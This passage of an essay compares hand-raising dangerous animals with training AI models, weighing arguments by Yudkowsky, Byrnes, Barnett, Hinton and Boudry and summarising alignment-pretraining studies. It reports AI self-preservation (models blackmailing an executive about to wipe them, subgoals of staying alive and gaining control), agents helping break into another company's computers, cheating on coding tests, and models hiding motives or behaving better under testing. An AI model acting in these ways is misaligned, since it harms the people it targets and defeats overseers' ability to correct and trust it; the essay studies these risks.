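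Treadwell didn't raise these wild bears, so his death isn't evidence about what a good upbringing can do. It isn't good evidence about bonds either, because the bears may never have been attached to him. Werner Herzog, who made the documentary *Grizzly Man* from Treadwell's footage, saw only "a half-bored interest in food" in their faces. If Herzog was right, the bears only tolerated Treadwell, and he mistook this for affection.

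One of the men who cleaned up the site where Treadwell died said Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith warns that AIs will be wearing human costumes. Developers train them to seem human, and an AI might also benefit from appearing more attached to us than it is. For years, Herbert Terrace misjudged what Nim was doing, even though Nim was presumably not trying to deceive him.

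Carlsmith still thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, and that some AIs may deserve care and respect even if they are dangerous. He also describes the filmmaker Craig Foster, who patiently befriended a wild octopus. Like Treadwell, Foster wanted to get close to a wild animal, but he had little to fear. He was safe because he was much stronger than the octopus, not because he was gentle, though gentleness can still be the right way to treat an animal.

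In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith allows that an AI with alien motives might still be safe. For example, image-recognition systems make some mistakes that no human would make, but can be reliable enough to use. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on an AI with such motives if it were smarter than us.

### Why kindness works on a child

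Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) that raising an AI with love would not make it kind. The title comes from a science fiction story he had heard second-hand. In the story, a captain explores a captured alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He removes the lever that controls this power and takes it to his own ship, where it still works. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to.

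Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake because they can see the lever move, while the machinery is hidden and always there. Parents can see how kindly they treat a child and compare themselves with harsher parents, but they can't see the parts of the child's brain that respond to kindness. Nearly every child has those parts, so parents rarely find out how a child without them would respond.

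He then borrows a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and respond to it. Someone who saw only the cold and then the coat might think the cold alone had produced the coat. In the same way, a child who becomes kind when people are kind to it has inherited a complicated response.

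Children don't just copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a broken mixture of languages turn it into a creole, a new language with a full grammar. But Soviet schools and posters failed to produce selfless citizens, because no known upbringing has that effect on humans.

Raising an AI with kindness might therefore do nothing to make it kind. If an AI only wants to make as many paperclips as possible, Yudkowsky says, it will still want that after a loving childhood. Its builders could try to make it become kind in response to kindness, but he thinks it would be easier to make it kind regardless of how people treat it. If they can't do that, they shouldn't rely on getting it to return kindness.

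Yudkowsky's claim about which kind of response is easier to produce has held up least well. He was imagining programmers who write an AI's responses line by line. Language models instead learn from human writing, in which people often return kindness for kindness, so a conditional response may now be the easier one to produce.

In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, published online alongside their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that learning to imitate a human trait doesn't give an AI that trait, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't get drunk. They cite ChatGPT's apparent enthusiasm for leading mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis as a sign that AIs have different values from ours.

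Drunkenness is a convenient example because it is a chemical state of the body, whereas kindness depends much more on what someone notices, wants and does. An AI that acted kindly in every situation, even when it could gain by doing otherwise, would have most of what we want from a kind AI, but nobody can watch it in every situation.

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri disagrees with Yudkowsky more fundamentally, arguing that an AI's training data and procedure matter more than its design, and that safety researchers should try to be good parents. Viteri thinks minds that work well tend to end up with similar values, because a society can't build advanced technology without cooperating on a large scale. But Viteri expects AI to become clever before it becomes wise, and thinks it might kill people in its "teenage years" and regret it later.

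In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked Viteri to imagine a chess program that wanders round a family home until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. The program would have a loving family but nothing like a human childhood. Most children learn to play with others because they want to, and Byrnes argues that this desire comes from the child's brain.

Byrnes argues directly from animals to AI in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. He writes that when people raise a wolf or a chimpanzee in a human family, the stories often end with somebody losing limbs. Nobody knows how often animals raised this way cause such injuries, even if he is right about the stories. He thinks an AI with good values would need suitable social instincts as well as suitable experience. If researchers could work out how human social instincts work and build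 them into a brain-like AI, he thinks raising it in a loving family would probably succeed.

Bharadwaj accepts some of this. A reader commenting on her essay *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?* objected that nobody would keep a wild tiger or grizzly at home, and that an AI may be far less like us than either. She agreed that an AI would have relational qualities only if people engineered them. She and Yudkowsky therefore disagree partly about what to build, not only about whether love is enough.

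### How far raised apes test Yudkowsky's claim

If Yudkowsky is right, the same upbringing should affect animals differently when they inherit different biology. The Kelloggs came close to testing this when they raised Gua, a chimpanzee, alongside their son Donald, and only Donald learned to say any words.

Affection had more effect on Gua. Chimpanzee infants depend on their mothers too, so she had probably inherited a response to being comforted. But affection didn't make her behave like a human child in every way.

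The embryo swaps in Novosibirsk are a stronger test because they separated inheritance from rearing. Yudkowsky recommends building in kindness and relying less on upbringing, and the tame foxes are an animal version of that approach.

The apes and foxes support the general claim that upbringing works through what an animal inherits, but they can't show what a particular AI would have in place of that inheritance. Chimpanzees share most of the evolutionary history that made human children respond to kindness, and an AI shares none of it. However, a language model learns from millions of pages of human writing, which no chimpanzee has done.

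Yudkowsky's argument also complicates the comparison with tigers. An AI that hasn't inherited a response to kindness hasn't inherited a tiger's hunting bite either. Yudkowsky says an AI wouldn't come to hate its programmers for mistreating it unless they had built in that response. People who expect a powerful AI to be dangerous therefore need a reason other than inherited instinct.

*'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports Hinton's view that a smart AI will soon adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Both would help with almost any task, since an AI can't finish a job if someone switches it off. An AI that harmed people in pursuit of these subgoals would be more like a person calmly removing an obstacle than a startled tiger. Dash's apparent bid for rank is the nearest animal example, but he was following a pattern common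 among male chimpanzees. We can't tell from the attacks by raised animals whether an AI would adopt Hinton's subgoals.

### The argument in seven premises

The full argument concludes that affection and a good upbringing aren't enough to make a powerful AI safe. It needs at least the following premises.

| | Premise | Do the animal cases support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dangerous animal can become attached to the people who raise it. | Yes, strongly |
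| 2 | Attachment doesn't reliably stop it from hurting people, including its carer. | Yes, but they don't show how often attachment fails |
| 3 | Upbringing works through inherited dispositions and can't simply replace them. | Yes, most clearly in the foxes |
| 4 | Years of good behaviour on ordinary days are weak evidence about unusual situations. | Yes |
| 5 | Training an AI is like raising an animal in these respects. | No |
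| 6 | A powerful AI could have aims or dispositions that lead it to harm people. | No |
| 7 | People might be unable to stop or undo the harm. | Only in part |

The animal cases support the premises about animals well, but those premises could all be true without implying anything about AI. The argument depends most on the claim that training an AI is like raising an animal, which no number of animal cases can establish. Someone who takes a relational approach can accept everything in the earlier cases and still reject that claim.

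The cases also give limited support to the fear that people couldn't stop a powerful AI. One attack can do permanent harm, as when Charla Nash lost her sight and her hands. But police were able to shoot Travis, and no animal in these cases endangered more than a few people. An AI that nobody could stop would be a much worse problem.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is modest. Bharadwaj and Aydin and colleagues could accept it, because they want to add to other safety measures, not replace them. It counts against a stronger view, suggested by one of Bharadwaj's readers, that a good relationship with AI may be the best we can hope for. It doesn't show that upbringing is useless, since even dogs need early contact with people.

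### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, a few months after the tiger cub interview, Hinton proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts". He thought people would fail if they tried to dominate something more intelligent than themselves. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He argued that most AIs with these instincts wouldn't want to lose them, because they wouldn't want people to die.

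Hinton returned to the idea at a Toronto conference in 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he said AIs should care more about us than about themselves, and that only such AIs could protect us from rogue ones. He called this "the best I can do here, so far".

In Hinton's proposal the AI is the parent, while in the others it is the child. Hinton agrees with the relational approach that care should be the goal, but he wants to build it into the AI's design. This answers Yudkowsky's objection in principle, since the AI would have the necessary machinery, but Hinton hasn't explained how to build it.

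*Recreating the caring drive* proposes searching for training data and a training goal that reliably produce something like an animal's drive to care for its young, then studying that drive and redirecting it towards people. It dismisses the idea that raising an AI like a child would make it friendly. Byrnes wants to copy a wider range of human social instincts while leaving out things like spite and lust for power. He warns that some good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

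Animal behavior offers some support for Hinton's idea, because maternal care can be powerful even in species that are dangerous to people. But it can go wrong when the mother's upbringing was unusual, as it did with a sheep that William Lemmon's daughter had reared by hand as a lamb. An AI with a caring instinct might also need the right upbringing.

Bharadwaj, who has two children, thinks Hinton's picture of mothers is a fantasy. She writes that her own patience runs out and that she has seen mothers disguise domination as care. "We are the parents here," she says of humans and AI. One reader replied that an AI needn't get tired or have anything else to care about. That answers her point about patience, but not her point about domination. A baby can get its mother to feed and comfort it, but the mother decides almost everything else.

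Another reader suggested that house cats are the best example of a weaker animal getting a more intelligent one to look after it, largely by appealing to people's maternal instincts. Many cats live very comfortably this way, but their owners decide whether they can go outside, whether they can have kittens and when a vet should put them down.

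## How making an AI differs from rearing an animal

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI progress, objected to Ajeya Cotra's comparison of AI to a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. He asked why she had picked a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, since he saw no strong reason to prefer either. People raise both by hand, but comparing AI to a chimpanzee suggests that it will turn on its carers, while comparing it to a retriever suggests that it will be loyal and helpful. Barnett suspected that people choose whichever animal fits what they already believe.

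He accepted that the chimpanzee example shows a well-raised AI could turn out dangerous, but he complained that listeners come away thinking this is likely. He didn't want to use the retriever as the comparison instead. He thought people should mostly drop such comparisons and argue from how AI systems work.

### Why not a golden retriever?

One critic replied that the retriever was the more selective example. People have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Even if we could eventually domesticate lions, we shouldn't expect to do it quickly.

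The point about time is good, but the point about numbers is weaker because people have never tried to domesticate most species. We would need to know how often serious attempts succeed, and nobody has counted the failures, such as Lyudmila Trut's attempt with river otters.

Barnett answered that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, so someone who takes one home gets a wild animal's temperament. AI developers, by contrast, train their models to behave well, which he thought was much closer to selective breeding than to taking an animal from the wild.

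Another critic thought the chimpanzee example was a useful reply to people who assume that an AI will become moral if we treat it as good parents treat a child, because it shows that appearances can deceive. Barnett agreed that appearances can deceive but asked for evidence that they do with AI, which no animal can provide.

In the same interview, Cotra had also said that AI wasn't like Google Maps, because programmers decided what the map should do and wrote code for it, whereas nobody produces an AI's behaviour that way. Barnett agreed, but thought the comparison with a chimpanzee should be judged just as strictly. Cotra's answer doesn't address the comparison with a retriever, because nobody writes a dog's behaviour line by line either.

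### What training does to a model

A language model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. They start out random, so before training the model produces gibberish.

Suppose the training text contains "The dog wagged its tail". The model takes the first four words and gives every possible next word a probability, perhaps only 2 per cent for "tail". The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would have raised or lowered that probability. It moves each weight a little in the direction that raises the probability, and moves it further where the effect is larger. This procedure is called gradient descent. Repeated over trillions of words, it turns weights that started as random numbers into a model that writes fluently.

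Pretraining adjusts the model to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning, the shorter second stage, adjusts it in much the same way but with different targets, such as answers that people prefer or code that passes a test.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent is less likely than evolution to produce real friendliness. Evolution had to fit its instructions for a human into about 750 megabytes of DNA, so it strongly favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and actually being good friends was a simple way to look that way. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly replies without anything like friendship behind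 them.

The same argument applies to breeding, which also works through genes. Trut's foxes were tamer and had lower levels of stress hormones, so selection had evidently changed more than their outward behaviour. But the argument only shows that gradient descent could find a shallow solution. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent also has some preference for simple solutions, but they don't measure its strength.

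### How far training resembles breeding

Training has something in common with both rearing and breeding.

| | Rearing an animal | Breeding animals | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people choose | How to treat one animal | Which animals have young | The text, the tasks and what counts as a good answer |
| What changes | That animal's habits and attachments | What the next generation inherits | The model's weights |
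| What passes on | No inherited change | The genetic part of the parents' advantage | All of it, to every copy |
| Time for one step | Days to years | A generation, or a year for foxes | Often seconds |

Barnett is right that training shapes a model more deeply than rearing shapes an animal. Gua's carers had to work with a chimpanzee's temperament, but a model has no temperament before training begins. Fine-tuning is a partial exception because the model has already learned a great deal from human text. It is a little like taming an animal that already has habits.

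Training also resembles rearing, because a single model learns from examples, but the two differ in what happens to the learning afterwards. The animals of one generation together go through many billions of steps of learning, as Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, but then they die and their young start again. A model's copies start with everything it learned, as if someone could raise one wolf well and every later wolf were born with its manners. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, cite an older description of cultural evolution as Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought that offspring inherit what their parents acquired.

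Companies also compare versions of a model and release the one they like best, which is closer to ordinary breeding. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich call today's AI domesticated because people control its reproduction by choosing which systems get built, copied and sold. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects competition between AIs to make them selfish, as natural selection often does with animals. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders can select for unselfishness, as they did with many dogs, and that AI developers have reasons to do the same.

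They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People bred some dogs to be aggressive, and an army could do the same with AI. Selection produces the traits people reward, including those they reward by accident.

A mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) assumes that serving people reduces an AI's ability to spread. If people reward helpful and self-directed AIs equally, selection never favours the helpful ones. Helpful AIs completely replace self-directed ones only if their expected extra reward is at least as large as this loss. When it is smaller, some helpful AIs may still survive because people help them recover after a disaster. All of these results depend on people being able to tell the two kinds apart.

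Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people who breed complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, and dogs turned out well on the whole. But a breeder who misses a fault in a dog endangers far fewer people than a catastrophic AI failure could, and can usually try again.

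A dog also can't work out what the breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI might do so and hide its motives until after its release, but they argue that this assumes the AI is already selfish, so it can't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but the risk remains if an AI can pick up such motives in some other way.

Because training an AI resembles breeding, a hand-raised chimpanzee is a poor model for it. A retriever isn't a good model either, because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know how retrievers behave around children, but they have known each new AI model for months at most.

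The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects both comparisons. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineers bear a different kind of responsibility for what they make. Sandra Herold didn't design the temperament of her chimpanzee, Travis, but an AI company chooses the text, tasks and scoring used to train its model and decides when to release it. The company therefore has less excuse than Herold if the model does harm.

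### Instincts and human motives

A tiger inherits a hunting bite, and a male chimpanzee inherits a readiness to fight for rank. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy contrasts the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world, which gave them fear, anger and strong drives for power and status. Language models learn to imitate human text, then to earn rewards for completing tasks and to win users' approval.

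In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces all goals and values to living things' constant need to keep themselves alive. A language model has no such need and takes its goals from the user's request, so he thinks it has no drive to preserve itself or dominate anyone.

Attacks by chimpanzees and big cats raised as family are a weaker warning about bonding with AI, because a language model hasn't inherited whatever made the tiger Mantacore ready to bite when Roy Horn fell.

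But human text is full of human motives. Heylighen thinks models absorb our values from it, and if so they could also absorb jealousy, ambition and revenge. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry similarly argues that language models behave deceptively because they learned from people with "foibles and inner demons", and so produce deceit where it fits the story. He doesn't count this as real deception, because the model has no interests of its own to serve.

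His distinction matters more for understanding what a model is than for predicting what it may do. A model that plays a schemer while it has access to a company's computers can do much of what a real schemer would do. Training for task rewards may also add a motive that no tiger has, which Karpathy describes as an urge to guess what a task's designers will reward.

### Knowing the rules

Nobody could explain to Travis that Charla Nash had come to help, but a language model can state the rule against hurting people, apply it to a new case and ask when it isn't sure. This difference considerably weakens the warning from the animal cases, because misunderstanding may have contributed to several of the attacks, including those by Travis and Mantacore.

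Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee following it, though. Brennan and colleagues analyse a simple agent that scores completing its task and obeying a rule separately. If the task's score is ahead by d points, the agent breaks the rule with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). When the rule is 5 points ahead (d = −5), the agent breaks it about 0.7 per cent of the time. If the task becomes valuable enough to be 5 points ahead, the agent breaks the rule 99.3 per cent of the time, although its scoring system hasn't changed.

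Real language models are far more complicated than this, but the example shows how an agent can understand a rule, usually obey it and still break it when enough is at stake. An absolute ban would prevent that, but Brennan and colleagues point out that it could do harm if the rule was mistaken.

### Affectionate words without attachment

Steven Byrnes's example of a chess program that spends ten years in a loving home playing against itself shows that a family can't raise something that takes no part in family life. Viteri replied that the argument was about AIs like language models, which can take part in a conversation and learn from it.

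Byrnes answered that AI models don't have anything like a human childhood either. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, whereas a model that has learned by imitation says it where people typically would. Children also don't need a huge library to learn from. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had never been exposed to a language created a new sign language among themselves. Byrnes thinks this shows that children's brains do something that imitation can't explain.

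The point about hunger also applies to "I love you". Boudry makes the same comparison, saying that an AI professing undying love shows only the appearance of romantic feeling. We don't have to share his certainty that the AI feels nothing, but its words can't settle the question, because they would sound much the same either way.

The evidence for attachment in animals came from their behavior, not words. Gua dragged Winthrop's coveralls around when he was out, and Lucy embraced Janis Carter when she had other company and didn't need food. These acts took effort and brought no obvious reward. A chatbot, by contrast, may reply affectionately because its training rewarded replies that users like.

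This difference strengthens the warning against trusting a bond. People who raised chimpanzees and lions were mostly right that the animal was fond of them, but they overestimated how much that fondness protected them. Someone who relies on an AI's affection could be wrong about whether the affection exists as well as how much it protects them.

### New models instead of puberty

A chimpanzee grows up gradually in its owners' house, and they can't stop it. Lucy would have been much easier to live with if the Temerlins could have kept her four years old. AI developers can do something like that, because a model doesn't become more capable by itself. New abilities come mainly when a company trains a new model or gives an existing one more tools and access. The company can also delay a release or keep using the old model.

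A grown tiger is the same animal its keepers raised, but a new AI model has different weights from its predecessors, so years of good behaviour by earlier models are only indirect evidence about it. Keepers also know roughly how strong a tiger will get, whereas nobody knows where the growth in AI abilities will stop.

Horn could shape Mantacore a little every day, but most chatbot users have no comparable influence. As Karpathy describes it, an ordinary chatbot starts each time from the same fixed weights, processes some text and stops. Some systems save notes about users, but a user's kindness doesn't change the weights unless the company uses their conversations for training.

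Later training can also undo earlier training. In a model by Brennan and colleagues, an agent learns good conduct from people and then enters an environment that rewards only finished tasks. Each exposure pushes it back towards putting the task first. More experience with people makes the good conduct harder to reverse, but this helps less if the agent forgets old experience. Their experiments used small neural networks, so they don't show how quickly this would happen in a large language model.

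These differences change the warning without making it clearly stronger or weaker overall. A chimpanzee's owner has to watch for signs of maturity, whereas an AI developer knows in advance when it will release or retrain a model and has to test again each time.

### Repeated tests and a look inside

Developers can test a model in a million simulated emergencies, starting it from the same weights every time and changing one detail at a time. Nobody could have staged even a thousand emergencies for Travis, and he would have remembered each one, so nobody could test separately the hairstyle, the car and the stuffed toy that may have confused him.

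Developers can test an AI many times, which weakens the warning that a good record is little guide to behaviour in unusual situations. By the same rule as for an animal's clean record, a million independent tests without a failure would let them be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about 3 in a million. Thirteen years with one chimpanzee can't provide nearly that much evidence.

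Even so, if people used the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of 3 in a million would mean 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests are like real use. If a model can recognise tests and behaves better during them, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

Researchers can also record the numbers inside a model as it works, alter some of them and see what changes, whereas Wasman and Flynn could only send a current into a few places in a cat's brain. But researchers understand only part of what they record, so inspection can find some faults but can't prove that a model has none.

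### Shared faults

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so if one has a fault, they all have it. By contrast, when the tiger Mantacore attacked Roy Horn, other tigers didn't become more dangerous.

If 1,000 tigers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking someone in a given year, there will be one attack a year on average, and keepers can learn from each. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of an AI model share a fault, and that an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would trigger the fault in all of them. The average is still one failure a year, but there would probably be no failures for centuries and then 1,000 at once.

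Copies don't always act alike, because they work on different tasks and see different text. Brennan and colleagues describe a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI tested roughly 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. About 700 helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, but investigators also found cases where agents refused or held back. The agents had communicated through a shared message board, so one agent's bad idea could spread even if the agents had no flaw in common.

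Copying an AI model can make a failure larger, but it also helps with repairs. A trainer who cures one tiger of a bad habit has to start again with the next, while a company can correct a model once and replace every copy it controls. It can't replace copies that other people have downloaded.

### An AI that people couldn't overpower

All the attacks by chimpanzees and big cats ended with people in control. People have guns, fences and tranquilliser darts because they are more intelligent than the animals, but they may not have that advantage over a future AI. Boudry and Friederich mention what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem". Gorillas now depend for their survival on humans, their more intelligent relatives, and humans could come to depend on AI in the same way.

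The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society, notes that people have never bred an animal to be more intelligent than themselves. In an earlier paper, which Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers mostly select for traits such as milk or fur that don't affect their control over the animal. They also argue that developers select AI for intelligence, which could affect their control over it.

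Boudry answers that chess computers became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability in one field needn't bring a desire for power. But a chess computer can only choose moves on a board. A system that can write code, use the internet and make plans would be a better test. The agents at OpenAI used such abilities to do things nobody had asked for.

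Boudry also doubts that AIs which escaped and copied themselves would wipe us out, because parasites rarely kill off their hosts and antivirus software has kept up with computer viruses. He concedes in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction. That exception is the most relevant case, because it involved a more intelligent species and less intelligent ones. Boudry expects well-behaved AIs to protect us from the escaped ones. They might, but we would first have to solve the original problem of knowing which AIs were well behaved.

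The difference in power strengthens the warning more than any other difference, because if an AI turned on people, they might not be able to stop it and try again. Having more power doesn't make an AI more likely to turn on people.

### What an analogy can establish

Byrnes disagreed with Barnett about analogies in general. He thought people should judge an analogy by the point it makes, and shouldn't rule out certain comparisons in advance. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and Shakespeare's comparison of someone to a summer's day works even though a person has no weather. Future AI will resemble domesticated animals in some ways and differ greatly in others, so we have to ask whether the likeness holds for the point at issue.

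*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* describes how arguments from analogy work. If something is true of B, and A is similar to B in the relevant ways, then it is also true of A. Most of the effort goes into showing that A and B share the relevant similarities.

Barnett still has reason to worry about the metaphors people choose. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 comparisons for AI, describes a 2011 study of attitudes to crime. People who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. The effect was limited, as most people in both groups still favoured law and order.

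One well-documented case of a chimpanzee or lion hurting a carer it loved is enough to show that affection doesn't always prevent harm, so we shouldn't assume that it would in an AI. A gentle retriever doesn't refute this, because one safe animal can't show that all animals are safe. It does show that people can deliberately produce a friendly animal that seldom does serious harm.

An analogy can also suggest a mechanism that people then have to look for in AI. Trut's foxes became gentle with people but not always with one another, so researchers know to check whether a model behaves well only in the ways its training rewarded. The attack that killed West Mathewson may have begun when one lioness redirected her aggression from the other lioness to him. That mechanism depends on a kind of arousal nobody has shown in a language model, so the case is much less informative about AI.

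Analogies are least useful for estimating probabilities. To estimate one from animals, we would have to count all the relevant cases, as Barnett says, not just those that support the picture we want. We would also have to decide which animals are relevant, and that choice would largely determine the answer, because a captive big cat is far more likely than a dog to kill someone. Adding more animals wouldn't help, because nobody knows which of them an AI most resembles.

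Some of Barnett's critics replied that they didn't need a high probability, because worrying too little about AI could lose us everything, while worrying too much would lose us time and some of its benefits. That can justify caution even when the risk is small, but it doesn't show how small the risk is. Barnett's own forecast, that AIs will fit into society because people shape and select them for human roles, needs evidence as much as Cotra's chimpanzee analogy does, and the best evidence on both will come from AI models.

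## What tests of AI models show about their upbringing

The Kelloggs had one chimpanzee and one child, so they couldn't find out how Gua would have turned out after a different childhood. AI researchers can train the same model several times, change only what it reads, and compare the results. Several teams have used this method to test whether early teaching, or teaching about a model's own character, still guides the model in situations its trainers didn't prepare it for.

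### Changing what a model reads first

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on very small models, with 124 million weights each. One aim was to train a model that wouldn't write offensive text. The team left offensive sentences in the pretraining text, but used software to score every sentence and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned what both kinds looked like, and the team then gave it the "good" marker first whenever they used it. Its writing scored an average of 0.0011 for offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. Using the markers from the start worked at least as well as ordinary pretraining followed by correction, and sometimes much better.

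Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, looked beyond rude language to conduct, and came closer to testing the kind of upbringing that Aydin and colleagues propose. They tested whether a model trained on text about badly behaved AIs comes to behave like them. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most mentions of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of extra documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

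The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The team wrote no documents to match 1,503 of the scenarios, to see whether the effect carried over to new ones. Afterwards, all four models went through identical fine-tuning. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the bad option.

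| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without | Matching scenarios, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents on bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents on good AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples helped much more than keeping the model away from bad ones, and the benefit survived fine-tuning. Extra bad examples did little harm when the team spread them throughout pretraining, and that model even ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model that has seen a lot of misconduct may be easier to correct.

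Random guessing would select the bad option half the time, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent may partly reflect a small model's confusion. The model trained on the good documents may have learned to recognise the right answer as much as it acquired a disposition to behave well. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long task.

Another result fits badly with the comparison to childhood. Winthrop Kellogg believed that learning has its deepest effects early in life. Tice's team added only about a tenth as many good documents, all in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. After fine-tuning, and with the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, this model also chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time. The content of the documents seems to have mattered more than how early they were used in training.

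OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up on a larger model, led by Korbak, who was by then at OpenAI. The team made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AIs, another on 230,000 about bad AIs, and the third on neither. They then gave all three the usual training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

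On Tice's own scenarios, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. In more realistic conversations, the version that had read about good AIs and the version that had read about bad ones mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks, including coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, the versions did not differ significantly on average. Perhaps reading stories about AI misconduct makes a model more alert to the issue, whether or not the AI in the story misbehaves.

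The two studies differ in model size, the timing of the documents and the later training, so we can't tell which difference made the effect fade. But OpenAI's tests are closer to how people use AI, and they count against the hope that training on good documents is enough to give a model a character that holds in every situation.

### Teaching a model its own character

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported better results. Claude's constitution is a document describing the character and values the company wants it to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about this constitution and on stories about AIs that lived up to it. They then used a fictional test in which an AI learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 65 per cent of trials without the extra training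 and 19 per cent with it. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

Tice's team had gotten poor results from classic novels rewritten to include a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The AI was often a minor character in those novels, while Anthropic's stories described the AI's reasons and inner struggles. That may explain the difference in results, but the models also differed greatly in size, and Kutasov's team say they don't know what makes a story effective.

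The same researchers compared training a model on good actions with training it on the reasons for them. After a model was trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, its misconduct rate, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate dropped to about 3 per cent. In the most efficient examples, a user rather than the AI faced a dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. A small set of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent, as good a result as that from a set of resisted temptations 28 times as large.

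Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, was trained on temptations similar to those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Its good behaviour was superficial, much like Gua's obedience.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. But that later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same result. The researchers don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also tested their own company's product, and their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct.

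### When later training points the other way

Brennan and colleagues found that later training can gradually undo good conduct in small neural networks. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models with up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter under which priority goes to qualified crews with the least work that year. The charter never mentions price. Another set described AIs that pick the cheapest crew.

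Two versions of the largest model each read 190 million tokens from one of the two sets of documents, then went through general training in following instructions. Both then practised on 8,192 assignments in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the team gave them assignments where the charter and the price conflicted, the version taught the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the version taught to seek profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The practice assignments were consistent with either rule, so the early documents determined which one each version usually followed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect, in which two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had read different descriptions of their character beforehand.

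Baines's team then replaced 164 of the practice assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The model that had been taught the charter now followed it only 13 per cent of the time. The one that had been taught to seek profit chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

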